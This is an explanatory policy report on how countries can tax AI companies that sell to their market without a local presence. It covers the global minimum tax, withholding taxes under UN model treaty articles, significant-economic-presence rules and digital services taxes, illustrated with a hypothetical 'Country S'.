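The 15% global minimum tax, which the first countries began to apply in 2024, reduces what an AI company can save by booking profit in a low-tax hub. But when a group pays too little tax in a hub, either the hub's government or the parent company's usually collects the difference. Country S, where the group has only customers, normally gets none of it. The 2021 agreement that created the tax also included a plan to move some profit to market countries, but it has stalled.

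### How to calculate the top-up tax

The tax applies to groups whose worldwide revenue reached €750 million in at least two of the previous four years. A fast-growing AI company is therefore exempt from it for its first two years above that level.

A group does the calculation separately for each country. It adds up the profits of all its companies there, starting from its financial accounts, and the income taxes on those profits. Dividing the taxes by the profit gives the effective tax rate. VAT, payroll taxes and electricity taxes don't count. If the rate is below 15%, the group deducts a percentage of its payroll and of its tangible assets in that country, such as buildings and chips, and owes a top-up tax on the remaining profit:

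Effective tax rate = income taxes ÷ profit

Top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − deduction for payroll and tangible assets)

Suppose the hub company in the Country S example keeps 370 million of the 400 million residual profit and pays its parent the other 30 million for earlier technology. The hub taxes the 370 million at 5%, which raises 18.5 million and is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum. The company spends 100 million a year on staff in the hub and has tangible assets there worth 1,000 million. The deduction rates for staff costs and tangible assets fall each year until 2033, so the table shows the top-up in 2026 and after the transition, with amounts in millions.

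| | 2026 | From 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction rate for payroll | 9.4% | 5% |
| Deduction rate for tangible assets | 7.4% | 5% |
| Exempt profit | 83.4 | 55 |
| Remaining profit | 286.6 | 315 |
| Top-up tax at 10% | 28.7 | 31.5 |

At the permanent rates, the hub company pays 50 million in total, or 13.5% of its profit. This is below 15% because 55 million of the profit is exempt from the top-up.

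The deduction is a rough allowance for a normal return on staff and equipment. An AI model is an intangible asset, however much it cost to train, so the top-up falls mainly on profit from models and other intellectual property.

A company that pays little tax because of past losses does not usually owe a top-up. If the hub company had lost 370 million in an earlier year and deducted that loss now, it would pay the hub no tax, but the loss would generally count as tax already paid at 15%. A model company with large past losses may therefore owe no top-up for years, even in a hub.

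### Why data centres reduce the top-up

An AI company can own far more equipment than most businesses with valuable intellectual property. The next table, also in millions, shows how the top-up changes with the hub company's tangible assets if its profit and payroll stay the same.

| Tangible assets in the hub | Top-up in 2026 | Top-up from 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 28.7 | 31.5 |
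| 3,000 | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 11.5 |

From 2033, an extra 1,000 million of equipment saves the company 5 million a year, or 0.5% of its value. That saving would rarely justify building a data centre, but it could influence where a group puts one it needs anyway, because the assets only count in the country where they are. A group that buys computing from a cloud company generally gets no deduction for the cloud company's machines.

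The deduction also protects tax holidays for data centres. The host in Country S had a profit of 15 million, wages of 5 million, and buildings and equipment worth 200 million. Suppose it belongs to a large group and Country S exempts it from company tax. From 2033, it could deduct 10.25 million and would owe 15% of the remaining 4.75 million, or about 0.7 million. In 2026, it could deduct 15.3 million, which is more than its entire profit, so it would owe no top-up tax. For now, the minimum tax does little to stop countries from undercutting each other's taxes to attract data centres like this one.

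### Who collects the top-up

The hub has the first claim. If it has a domestic top-up tax that meets the agreed standard, it collects the whole 31.5 million. If it doesn't, the parent's country can collect the money under the income inclusion rule. If neither country collects it, other countries can use the undertaxed profits rule, which divides the top-up according to their shares of the group's employees and tangible assets.

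The number of customers in a country makes no difference at any stage. The provider in the original example has no employees or assets in Country S, so the country's share is zero. Suppose it had a subsidiary there with 1% of the employees and 0.2% of the tangible assets that the group has in countries using the undertaxed profits rule. The two percentages count equally, so Country S would receive 0.6% of the top-up, or about 0.2 million, but only if neither the hub nor the parent's country had collected it. A domestic top-up tax would raise nothing for Country S, because the subsidiary already pays 20% on its own profit.

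A hub gains by collecting the top-up tax itself if its multinationals would otherwise have to pay it elsewhere. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, found that 62 of the 218 countries and territories they could check had a domestic top-up tax by 2026. Only 47 had an income inclusion rule and 33 an undertaxed profits rule, while 155 had none of the three. Countries were more likely to adopt a domestic top-up tax if their main foreign investors came from countries with an income inclusion rule, which suggests that the threat of losing the revenue to another country influences their decision.

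Some domestic top-up taxes are not yet officially recognized. The official register listed 50 by May 2026, according to PwC's *OECD attempts to address Global Minimum Tax compliance concerns* (2026).

### The January 2026 exemption for American groups

The United States never adopted these rules, and it objected to other countries using them to tax American companies. In January 2026, the countries in the agreement accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement, set out in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). It exempts groups whose parent is in a country with an approved tax system. To qualify, the country must have a company tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% on profits reported in financial accounts, and a broad tax on its companies' foreign income.

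The official register listed the United States as eligible on the day the arrangement came out, according to PwC's *OECD publishes Pillar Two Side-by-Side System* (2026). No other country had qualified by mid-2026, Koch and colleagues note, but others can apply in 2027 or 2028.

For financial years starting in 2026 or later, an American group can choose to be exempt from top-up tax under the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on its profit both in the United States and abroad. Domestic top-up taxes still apply, and a hub that exempted American groups from its domestic top-up tax would lose recognition for that tax. The hub calculates its top-up without counting US tax on the same profit, so it still collects first, and the United States must credit the hub's tax as it does other foreign income taxes.

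Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the arrangement as a response to American concerns, made in return for a renewed commitment to give domestic top-up taxes priority. The table shows who can now collect the 31.5 million in the example.

| Parent's country | Hub has a domestic top-up tax | Hub has none |
|---|---|---|
| A country with an income inclusion rule | The hub | The parent's country |
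| United States | The hub | Nobody, but the US charges its own tax |
| China | The hub | Countries with an undertaxed profits rule |

The American tax can nearly replace the missing top-up. At 12.6%, the United States would charge 46.6 million on the hub company's 370 million. After crediting 90% of the 18.5 million in tax paid to the hub, it would collect about 30 million.

But the United States combines a group's foreign profits before applying the credit, while the global minimum tax treats each country separately. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, argues that this makes it easier for American companies to keep using tax havens. If the group also earned 370 million in a country that taxed it at 25%, the American tax on both profits would be 93.2 million before credits. The credits would be 99.9 million, so the United States would collect nothing and the hub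 profit would be taxed only at the hub's 5%.

### American and Chinese AI companies

An American AI company that books profit in a hub with a domestic top-up tax, such as Ireland, pays the same as before, but it can save money by booking profit in a hub without one. Koch and colleagues list the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands as places that charge no company tax and had no domestic top-up tax by 2026.

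This matters most to groups that are already profitable, because loss-making companies have little foreign profit to tax. The exemption also benefits a company that keeps its model in the United States and pays about 14% there on foreign sales, because other governments can't use the undertaxed profits rule to collect the missing percentage point.

Chinese groups have no such exemption. China has taken no substantive steps to adopt the minimum tax, but a large Chinese AI company still owes domestic top-up taxes in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. If it has staff or equipment in a European country with an undertaxed profits rule, that country may also collect a share of any top-up tax that no other country has claimed.

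This could include a top-up on profit earned in China. China's ordinary company tax rate is 25%, but approved high-technology companies pay 15% and get extra deductions for research, which can bring their effective rate below the minimum. Koch and colleagues expect companies without an exemption to consider keeping their activities out of countries that use the undertaxed profits rule. The global minimum tax does not apply to AI developers with less than €750 million in revenue, whichever country they come from.

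### Tax incentives that avoid the top-up

Tax incentives normally lower a group's effective rate and can lead to a top-up tax. The January package lets a group count some of them as tax it has paid. To qualify, an incentive must be generally available and depend on how much the company spends or on the quantity of physical goods it makes, so a low tax rate on profit from an AI model doesn't qualify.

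A group can count up to 5.5% of its payroll or depreciation in the country each year, whichever is larger. It can instead choose a limit of 1% of its tangible assets, excluding land.

Suppose the hub raised its tax rate to 15% and gave the company a credit of 11 million for buying chips. The company's tax would fall from 55.5 million to 44.5 million, or 12% of its profit. From 2033, the earlier rules would add a top-up of 9.4 million. If the company's depreciation were 200 million a year, its limit would be exactly 11 million and it would owe no top-up. Letting a company deduct the cost of chips sooner doesn't usually lead to a top-up either, because the calculation counts postponed tax.

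The original rules already treated refundable credits favourably. A government pays these credits in cash if a company owes too little tax to use them. Suppose the hub charged 15% on the 370 million and returned 37 million as a refundable credit. It would keep 18.5 million, as it did with a 5% tax rate. But the calculation adds the 37 million to the company's profit instead of subtracting it from the company's taxes. The effective rate becomes 55.5 divided by 407, or 13.6%, and the top-up from 2033 is only 4.8 million instead of 31.5 million.

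According to Koch and colleagues, countries including Ireland, Singapore, Hungary and Barbados have introduced or redesigned tax credits to get favourable treatment under the minimum tax. Bermuda introduced a 15% company tax for large multinationals in 2025 and then added credits to remain attractive to them.

### How much money it raises

The OECD's revenue estimates have varied widely over the years. Most of the figures in the table come from *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026), a critical article by a tax specialist at the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours low taxes. The last figure comes from the OECD (2026).

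| OECD estimate | What it covers | Extra revenue, share of world company tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Minimum tax and the plan for market countries | About 4% |
| 2023 | Minimum tax | 9% |
| 2024 | Minimum tax | 6.5–8.1% |
| July 2026 | Minimum tax in its first year, 2024 | 2.4–3.4% |
| July 2026 | Yearly forecast, including the American exemption | 3.2–5.4% |

The first-year figure for the global minimum tax is €79 billion to €109 billion, Leigh Thomas reported for Reuters. It comes from *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*. The paper compares companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. Companies above the threshold paid higher effective rates in 2024, and the OECD found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. But companies near the threshold are far smaller than Google or Microsoft, so the results may not apply to the largest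 AI groups.

Michel thinks it is too early to be reassured about investment. He calculates from other research that the measured rise in effective tax rates, 1.7 percentage points, would eventually reduce investment by about 8%. This may overstate the effect, because the deduction for payroll and equipment shields some of the return on new investment from the tax.

The estimates don't isolate the cost of the American exemption. The OECD's 2026 forecast is lower than its 2024 forecast, but it also used newer data, a revised model and more realistic assumptions about which countries had adopted the tax. Michel argues that the exemption has cost little, because the estimated rise in effective rates was larger when the OECD left American groups out of its sample. But that result comes from a year when temporary relief also protected many groups, and it doesn't show how American companies will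 behave now that they have a lasting exemption.

### Early revenue in the hubs

Ireland expects the minimum tax to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax.

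A hub can gain even if some companies leave. In the Country S example, the hub's revenue rises from 18.5 million to 50 million if it collects the top-up itself. If the company kept the same staff and equipment there, its profit in the hub would have to fall by more than half, from 370 million to below 160 million, before the hub collected less than it would without the minimum tax.

*A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) uses an economic model to show that a minimum rate close to 15% reduces tax revenue in havens but raises it elsewhere, with a net gain worldwide. The early windfalls don't disprove this, because companies may take years to move their profits. John Vella, an Oxford tax specialist quoted by Speck, expects many to wait and see how the rules settle.

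### Effects on tax competition

The minimum tax leaves hubs less room to compete, even with the American exemption. In July 2026, the OECD forecast that, with the exemption, effective tax rates in hubs would rise by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points and profit shifting would fall by 22.6% to 44.6%. The OECD had expected larger effects before the exemption. *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* forecast a fall in low-taxed profit, which RegFollower reports as a drop from 36% of all profit to about 7%.

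Countries also appear to have stopped cutting their official tax rates. Koch and colleagues found that the average company tax rate in OECD countries fell from 24.7% in 2015 to 23.3% in 2021, then rose to 24.2% by 2025. In countries and territories that charged less than 15% in 2021, the average rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. The minimum tax is a plausible cause, but governments also needed money after the COVID-19 pandemic.

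The American exemption weakens one of a hub's main reasons to collect the tax. A hub without a domestic top-up tax used to risk losing the money to another government. If most of its multinationals are American, it may now do better by not having the tax and attracting more of them. The countries in the agreement have promised to finish a review by 2029, partly to check whether profit is moving to places without domestic top-up taxes.

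### Objections from developing countries

Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join the 2021 agreement. The African Tax Administration Forum, which represents African tax authorities, had asked for a minimum rate of at least 20%. In the example, a 20% rate would raise the top-up from 31.5 million to 47.3 million and make the hub less attractive to multinationals, but Country S still wouldn't receive any of the money.

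According to RegFollower, the OECD presents domestic top-up taxes as a way to protect tax revenue, particularly in developing countries. Kenya has since introduced one. A country that has given large multinationals generous tax holidays can use such a tax to recover some of the money without breaking its promises. The tax brings in little where foreign companies report hardly any profit or already pay more than 15%.

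The tax is also hard to administer. PwC reports that many tax authorities had not released the necessary forms or technical instructions six weeks before the first returns were due on June 30, 2026. A small tax authority might have to train specialists to collect very little, such as the 0.7 million that Country S could recover from its data centre starting in 2033.

Poorer countries are also at a disadvantage when they compete through tax credits. A tax holiday requires no cash from the government, but with a refundable credit the government may have to pay the company before it has made any profit. The rules treat refundable credits more generously than tax holidays, which favours governments that can afford them.

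Another part of the 2021 agreement, the subject-to-tax rule, could bring Country S some revenue. It lets a country tax certain payments between companies in the same group if the recipient's country taxes them at less than 9%. Country S would first need to change its treaty with the hub. The rule also doesn't cover payments from ordinary customers, so it would help only if the provider had a local subsidiary.

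## Withholding taxes and taxable presence without an office

Country S gets almost nothing from the global minimum tax, because it has only customers. It has two ways to charge income tax on a provider with no local office. It can make local customers deduct tax from what they pay, or it can pass a law that treats a large volume of local sales or users as a taxable presence. A 10% deduction from business payments would raise 70 million a year. The law might raise nothing, because the usual rules for dividing profit may assign none of it to a country that has only customers. Tax treaties often rule out both methods.

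### Deducting tax from the payment

Suppose a business in Country S owes the provider 100 for AI services. Under a 10% withholding tax, it sends 90 to the provider and 10 to its own government. The government doesn't have to find the provider or check its accounts, because it can hold the local business responsible for the tax. Businesses pay the provider 700 million a year, so the tax raises 70 million.

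Businesses also deduct that 700 million from their taxable profit, which costs Country S 140 million in company tax. A 10% withholding tax recovers half of that. The *Co-Coordinators' Report* (2025) of the UN Tax Committee, the group of experts that maintains the UN's model treaty, treats the lost company tax as a sufficient reason to let the customer's country tax the payment. A minority of the committee rejected this argument because, in their view, a deduction for a genuine business cost gives a country no claim on the supplier's income.

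### How much of the profit the tax takes

A withholding tax applies to the whole payment, with no deduction for the provider's chips, electricity or engineers. If a company has sales of 100 and a profit margin of 40%, its profit is 40. A 10% tax on the sales is 10, which is a quarter of the profit. In general:

Share of profit taken = tax rate ÷ profit margin

The table applies this to the 700 million that businesses pay, with amounts in millions. Profit here means rent, because the costs in the Country S example already include a normal return.

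| Provider's profit margin | Profit | Withholding tax at 10% | Share of profit taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 280 | 70 | 25% |
| 20% | 140 | 70 | 50% |
| 10% | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| 5% | 35 | 70 | 200% |

At a 40% margin, a withholding tax of 8% would take the same share of the profit as Country S's 20% company tax. But no single rate suits every seller. In an example from the UN Tax Committee, a consultant earns fees of 300,000 and has costs of 250,000. A 5% tax on the fees is 15,000, or 30% of the consultant's profit.

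Among AI companies, the tax would be hardest on those that mainly resell other companies' models. Suppose a foreign application company receives 100 from a customer in Country S, pays 70 for access to a model and has other costs of 20. The 10% tax on the 100 takes its whole profit of 10. The company that supplies the model may have a much higher margin, but it pays Country S nothing because its customer, the application company, is abroad.

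The tax also applies to companies that are losing money. Anthropic had an operating loss of 3% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a 10% tax on its foreign sales would have increased that loss. Country S benefits because it collects money early. In the earlier example of a provider with past losses of 1,000 million, an ordinary company tax raised at most 16 million in the first year, while the withholding tax would raise 70 million straight away.

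The provider may be able to subtract the withholding tax from what it owes at home. If its home country taxes the 280 million of profit at 20%, it owes 56 million there. With a full credit, it pays the home country nothing, and its total tax rises by only 14 million, to 70 million. Most of Country S's revenue is then money the home country would otherwise have collected. Without a credit, the provider pays both taxes, a total of 126 million, or 45% of its profit.

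Treaties normally require the home country to give relief, but a company with no treaty to rely on may not get it. Cole (2026), in *Tariffs by Another Name*, notes that countries typically give credits only for foreign taxes on net income, so they may refuse one for a tax on gross revenue. A loss-making company has no home tax to set a credit against.

### Contracts that pass the tax to the buyer

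A provider can avoid the cost of a withholding tax with a gross-up clause, which guarantees it a fixed amount after tax. If businesses in Country S must ensure that the provider still receives 700 million, they pay 778 million in total, of which 78 million goes to the government as withholding tax. They deduct the extra 78 million from their taxable profit, so their company tax falls by about 16 million. The treasury therefore gains 62 million, but local businesses lose the same amount, so the country as a whole gains nothing.

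Such clauses were one of the minority's main objections in the UN committee. The majority replied that a provider may be unable to insist on one if it would lose customers to competitors. An AI provider whose model is well ahead of the others could insist more easily than one whose customers could do the same work with an open-weight model hosted in Country S, without any withholding tax.

Cole compares these taxes to a tariff on business inputs. Even without a gross-up clause, a local business that pays more for a foreign service may pass the cost on to its own customers or lose export sales.

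### Royalty, technical service or business profit

If Country S has no treaty with the provider's home country, it can tax the payment under its own law, whatever the payment is for. If there is a treaty, the tax depends on which article covers the payment. The customer's country usually can't tax ordinary business profit unless the provider has a taxable presence there, but many treaties let it tax royalties up to a maximum rate, and some also let it tax fees for technical services.

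A royalty is a payment for know-how or for the right to use a copyright, a patent, a secret process or something similar. Hebous and colleagues explain that, in the traditional view, someone who pays for ordinary software is mainly paying to use a copy of the program, not the copyright in it. The payment is therefore business profit, like the price of a book. On this view, an AI subscription is even less like a royalty, because the customer doesn't receive a copy of the model.

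The test for know-how leads to the same result. Under OECD guidance reproduced in the UN Tax Committee's *Co-Coordinator's Report* (2023), a seller of know-how hands over existing confidential information and has little more to do. A seller of services uses its own expertise for the customer without passing it on, and usually has much higher continuing costs. An AI provider keeps its model secret and pays for computing each time it answers a question, so it looks like a seller of services.

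Metered access, in which a software developer pays for each piece of text the model processes, should normally be treated like a subscription. Payment for a licence to copy the model and sell it to others would be much closer to a royalty.

Some countries define royalties more broadly. They argue that any use of software involves some use of its copyright, or that software is like rented equipment, which some treaties cover in their royalty article. Malaysia has extended its domestic definition to include payments for images or sounds sent electronically.

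It is harder to decide whether an AI subscription is a technical service. Article 12A, which the UN added to its model in 2017, lets the customer's country tax fees for managerial, technical or consultancy services. Under the UN's commentary, the article covers a database customised for one client but not access to a ready-made one, which is a routine service even though building the database took technical skill. De Lima Carvalho, de Campos Martins and Bez-Batti (2024), in *AI Prompt Engineering and the U.N. Model Treaty*, conclude that for the article to apply, the seller must use its expertise on what the client is buying. They also think the article is meant to cover human expertise.

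By that reasoning, a standard AI subscription is routine, while a model that the provider's engineers adapt to one bank's documents may be a technical service. But unlike a database, a model composes a new answer to each customer's question, so a tax authority could argue that it applies expertise on the customer's behalf. The provider could reply that nobody at the company did any work for that customer.

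Countries treat automated services differently. Brazil's rules count services from "automated structures with clear technological content" as technical, so they could cover an AI subscription. The treaty between India and the United States is narrower because it generally requires the seller to make technical knowledge or skills available to the buyer, not just use them to provide the service. A business that buys a finished contract review from an AI model doesn't learn how to build the model, so the purchase probably wouldn't meet that requirement.

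### Articles 12B and 12AA and the change on software

Whether a service is technical has mattered less since 2021, when the UN added Article 12B to its model tax treaty. The article covers automated digital services, such as cloud computing, online advertising and search engines, which need little human involvement once they are running. An AI subscription fits this description well. The commentary recommends a tax of 3% to 4% of the payment, but the provider can choose to pay tax on its net profit instead, which helps companies with low margins or losses.

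In *The Digital Economy, Global Tax Reforms and Developing Countries* (2024), Heckemeyer, Schulz and colleagues expected Article 12B to raise less revenue for developing countries than the now-stalled plan to move some profit to market countries, even though that plan covered far fewer companies.

Article 12AA, which replaces Article 12A, is broader still and applies to "any payment in consideration for any service". The UN committee approved it in March 2025, and it appears in the new model treaty released on August 28, 2026, according to IBFD's *UN Tax Committee Releases 2025 UN Model Tax Convention* (2026). The article applies even if the seller has no office in the customer's country and does none of the work there. Some members wanted to limit it to services that the seller physically performs in one of the two treaty countries, which could have excluded an AI model running on computers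 in a third.

If a treaty includes both Article 12AA and Article 12B, Article 12B takes priority for automated services. If it includes only Article 12AA, that article covers these services. Article 12AA has no recommended rate, so the two governments have to negotiate one.

The new model treaty also expands the definition of royalties to include payments for the use of any software, whether or not the customer uses the copyright. The UN committee's 2023 draft gives the example of a company that pays a foreign owner for human-resources software. Supporters compared paying for software to renting a machine, while opponents still compared it to buying a book.

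The change may reopen the question of how to classify AI. A customer who types a question into a chatbot is using software, but is also paying the provider to run it and produce an answer. The guidance for mixed contracts is to divide the payment, or to classify all of it by the main purpose if the rest is minor. That doesn't settle how to classify an AI subscription, because the software and the service are hard to separate.

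The answer could make a large difference to the tax collected, because Article 12B doesn't apply to royalties. The table shows how much tax, in millions, Country S would collect from business payments under each label. The rates are illustrative, and each row assumes that the treaty includes the article named.

| Label | Article | Maximum rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business profit | 7 | No tax without a taxable presence | 0 |
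| Royalty | 12 | 10% | 70 |
| Technical service | 12A | 10% | 70 |
| Automated digital service | 12B | 3% | 21 |
| Any other service | 12AA | 5% | 35 |

At these rates, Country S would want to call the subscription a software royalty, while the provider would want to call it an automated service. The UN committee points out that countries can avoid such disputes by setting the same maximum rate for royalties and services. Oguttu (2026), in *Some Policy Reflections on the Envisaged New Article 12AA (Fees for Services)*, warns that the new article may increase uncertainty unless the UN coordinates it with its other reforms on services.

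### Why household payments are hard to reach

Households in Country S pay the provider 300 million a year, so a 10% tax on their subscriptions would raise another 30 million. But a household doesn't keep business accounts or file returns for tax it has withheld, and the government can't audit every subscriber. The old Article 12A excluded services for personal use, but Articles 12B and 12AA include them. The UN committee expects many countries won't tax them in practice.

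A government can make banks and card companies deduct the tax. Uruguay does this for online films and other audiovisual services. Paraguay makes business customers withhold the tax themselves and has financial intermediaries withhold it for consumers. A card company can deduct the tax only if it can tell which payments to tax. It may see the seller's name and the amount but not whether the customer bought an AI subscription. If the customer subscribed through an app store, it may not see the AI company's name.

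Household payments are easier to tax if the provider has a local subsidiary. In the earlier example, the subsidiary collected 1,000 million from businesses and households and paid 920 million to the rest of the group. A 10% tax on that payment would raise 92 million, far more than the 6 million the subsidiary pays in company tax. But the tax would give the provider a strong reason to close the subsidiary and sell to households directly from abroad.

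### What wide use of Article 12AA might do

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, commissioned the main estimate of Article 12AA's effects from the consultancy Oxford Economics. According to the ICC's *Economic impact of Article 12AA* (2026), wide use of the article would reduce developing countries' exports of technical and professional services by about 4.2% and their imports by 4.1%. Withholding taxes would bring their governments another $7.0 billion a year. But these countries' economies, excluding industries such as oil and mining, would be about 0.08% smaller, which would cost their governments $7.0 billion in tax revenue. Other effects on trade in services bring the total revenue loss to $7.2 billion.

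For its estimate, Oxford Economics assumed that nearly all developing countries would charge at least 15% on payments for foreign services. They would then renegotiate many of their treaties, capping the rate at 3% in treaties with rich countries and 10% in treaties with each other. Oxford Economics combined these rates with earlier research by Liu, Klemm and Lal, who found that trade in the affected services between two countries falls by 1% for each percentage point of withholding tax. Oxford Economics then used models of world trade to work out the effects on the wider economy, and assumed that tax revenue would fall roughly in line with output.

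The Tax Justice Network's *Disservicing the South* (2026), a reply by a group that campaigns against tax avoidance, points out that Liu and colleagues found little evidence that a country's total payments for foreign services fell. Buyers seemed to switch to suppliers in countries that faced a lower tax. The group concludes that the effect on total trade should be zero. This goes too far, because buyers could not switch in the same way if every supplier faced the same tax.

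Its other objections are stronger. China and India supply 57% of developing countries' exports of these services, so they dominate the total. Four out of five developing countries in the sample import more of them than they export, and the sample excludes 42 of Africa's 54 countries. The model also omits any benefit from spending the new revenue. The overall loss of $241 million is so small compared with the gains and losses behind it that governments would come out ahead if the loss from lower output were 4% smaller. ICC anticipated such doubts and reports that several other versions of the model produced larger losses.

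The estimate is a poor guide to a tax on AI subscriptions because it excludes automated digital services, which Article 12B covers. Also, unlike India or the Philippines, Country S mainly buys these services and has few exports for other countries to tax in return.

### Counting sales or users as a taxable presence

A government can instead bring the provider into its ordinary company tax by changing the definition of a taxable presence. India, Indonesia, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Slovakia have adopted versions of this, usually called "significant economic presence". India's test is based on revenue and contact with users, while Colombia's is based on deliberate and systematic dealings with its market and a minimum number of customers.

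Country S could pass a law under which annual sales of 10 million create a taxable presence. The provider's annual sales there are 1,000 million, so it would have one. Country S would then have to decide how much of the provider's profit to tax. The provider has no staff or equipment in Country S and makes no decisions there. The arm's length principle would assign the taxable presence only the profit an independent company would earn for doing the same work, so the taxable profit could be zero.

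The provider would thus owe less than if it had opened a sales office, because the local subsidiary in the earlier example earned 30 million for its routine work.

A government can avoid this problem by assuming a profit margin. Kenya treats 10% of a foreign provider's local digital revenue as profit and taxes it at 30%, so the provider pays 3% of that revenue. The same rule would raise 30 million in Country S, or 7.5% of the provider's rent. It would cover sales to households as well as businesses, because the provider itself would have to file a return.

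A tax that assumes a fixed profit margin works much like a withholding tax at a low rate. Kenya's tax would take 60% of the profit of a provider whose real margin is 5%, and a provider making a loss would still have to pay. If Country S assumed a 40% margin and charged its usual 20% rate, it would collect 80 million, as much as from a tax on the provider's actual rent. But that is 8% of revenue, or 80% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin.

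### Kenya, Nigeria and India

Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax on the revenue of foreign digital companies in 2021. By 2024 it was raising only $5 million a year, according to Human Rights Watch. Kenya switched to the 3% charge in December 2024. The two taxes together raised $12 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026.

These receipts suggest that companies declared about $330 million of revenue under the old tax and about $400 million under the new one, if nearly all of the $12 million came from the 3% charge. Most of the increase in receipts would then be due to the higher rate. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States, so a treaty doesn't explain why it collects so little from American companies. Human Rights Watch blames the difficulty of enforcing a tax on companies based abroad. If a company with no staff or property in Kenya doesn't file a return, the government has little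 to seize.

Nigeria deals with this by combining the two methods. It treats a large enough digital business as taxable in Nigeria but collects the tax through withholding, and the amount withheld is the final tax. Like other withholding taxes, this works best when the customers are businesses. Hebous and colleagues note that it blurs the line between taxing a foreign company's profit and taxing the payment.

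India's rule has less effect on American AI companies because India's tax treaty with the United States still requires an ordinary taxable presence before India can tax their business profit. The treaty's article on technical fees probably doesn't cover a standard subscription. India also tried separate levies on digital revenue but has repealed them. A company from a country that has no tax treaty with India could still owe tax under the domestic rule, but India would then have the same difficulty deciding how much of the company's profit to tax.

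### Treaties that block these taxes

ICC finds that about 87% of developing countries have a withholding tax on foreign technical services in their domestic law, at a median rate of 15%. But treaties often prevent them from charging it. About 77% of developing countries' treaties with rich countries don't allow the tax, and neither do 63% of their treaties with each other.

The UN model treaty is a starting point for negotiations, so its new articles change this only when two governments put them in a treaty. By mid-2026 no treaty in force included Article 12B or 12AA. DDTCNews' *Article 12AA of the UN Model* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a country first needs a domestic law imposing the tax and then has to renegotiate its treaties one at a time. A small country has little to offer in return, and may accept a low rate or give up the tax to attract investors. OECD members have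 seldom agreed even to the narrower Article 12A.

The UN committee has proposed a fast-track method for changing many treaties at once, and governments are also negotiating a broader UN tax convention. A country could instead cancel a treaty, but Human Rights Watch finds that governments typically gain little from doing so on their own because they still struggle to collect the tax.

One treaty can also undermine the others. Suppose Country S has no treaty with the provider's home country and charges 10%, but has an old treaty with the hub that bans withholding on services. If the provider signs its contracts through the hub company, Country S loses the 70 million. Hebous and colleagues cite an estimate that companies route 13% to 25% of cross-border royalty payments for tax reasons.

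Treaties usually give the lower rate only to the "beneficial owner" of the payment, meaning a company that can use the money without having to pass it on. A company that only forwards payments therefore doesn't get the lower rate, but a hub company that owns the rights to the model under a cost-sharing agreement and can keep the profit may still get it.

Another safeguard in the 2025 UN model, the subject-to-tax rule, lets the customer's country tax income without the treaty's limits if the seller's country taxes that income below an agreed minimum rate. Unlike the similar rule in the 2021 agreement, it covers payments between unrelated companies, so it could apply to ordinary AI subscriptions. If the minimum were 9% and the hub taxed the provider at 5%, Country S could charge its full 10% and collect the 70 million. But the hub would first have to accept the rule in its treaty with Country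 S, and it could later stop the rule from applying by raising its own tax to 9%.

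## Digital services taxes and US retaliation

A digital services tax (DST) lets a country tax a foreign company's local sales without renegotiating its treaties. Most existing DSTs would raise little from AI, because they cover online advertising and marketplaces but not subscriptions. Country S could write a broader tax, but it would risk American tariffs that cost its exporters more than the tax raised.

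### How the British tax works

Britain introduced its DST in April 2020. It is a 2% tax on the revenue that groups earn from British users of their social media services, search engines and online marketplaces. A group owes the tax only if these services bring in more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. The first £25 million is exempt, so a group with £225 million of British search revenue pays 2% of £200 million, or £4 million.

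The amount a company owes under Britain's digital services tax doesn't normally depend on its profit. However, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), a service with an operating margin below 2.5% can choose a lower charge based on that margin. At a margin of exactly 2.5%, the ordinary 2% tax on revenue takes 80% of the profit. Britain also halves its charge on a marketplace transaction if the other party is in a country with a similar tax.

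Very few companies pay the tax. Hebous and colleagues report that 18 groups paid it for 2020–21, and that five of them paid about 90% of the total. By 2023–24 the number of groups had risen to 25.

Each group calculates the tax itself and files one return a year. The British tax authority, HMRC, has found no avoidance or fraud, partly because a company can't reduce a tax on revenue by inflating its costs. Country S might find the tax harder to collect. Many DST laws make all of a group's local companies liable for the group's bill, but the provider has no company in Country S. The provider might pay anyway to protect its reputation, though Kenya's low receipts from its own digital tax are a reason to doubt this.

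### Assigning revenue to a country

Suppose a company in one country pays a platform in a second country to show advertisements to people in a third. A DST assigns the revenue to the third country, where the viewers are. That country couldn't collect a withholding tax on the revenue, because nobody there makes a payment. Platforms use internet addresses, device locations and user profiles to estimate where viewers are. For a marketplace, a DST usually assigns revenue by the location of the buyer or seller, which a delivery address may show.

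Hebous and colleagues find that countries whose digital services taxes cover cloud computing or streaming often assign the revenue to the paying customer's location. This rule would be simple to apply to AI subscriptions, but it would leave a gap when the customer is a multinational. If a foreign bank's head office buys AI access for its staff in Country S, the revenue is assigned to the head office's country rather than to Country S.

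Country S could instead divide the fee according to where people use the service. If the bank paid 10 million and a fifth of the users worked in Country S, 2 million would be taxable there. Some countries allow a similar formula, based on a platform's local and worldwide users, when better data are missing.

### Why treaties don't block it

Income tax treaties limit taxes on income, but a digital services tax (DST) is a tax on sales, and companies can't subtract it from their corporate income tax bill. Governments designed it this way so they could tax companies whose profits the treaties prevent them from taxing.

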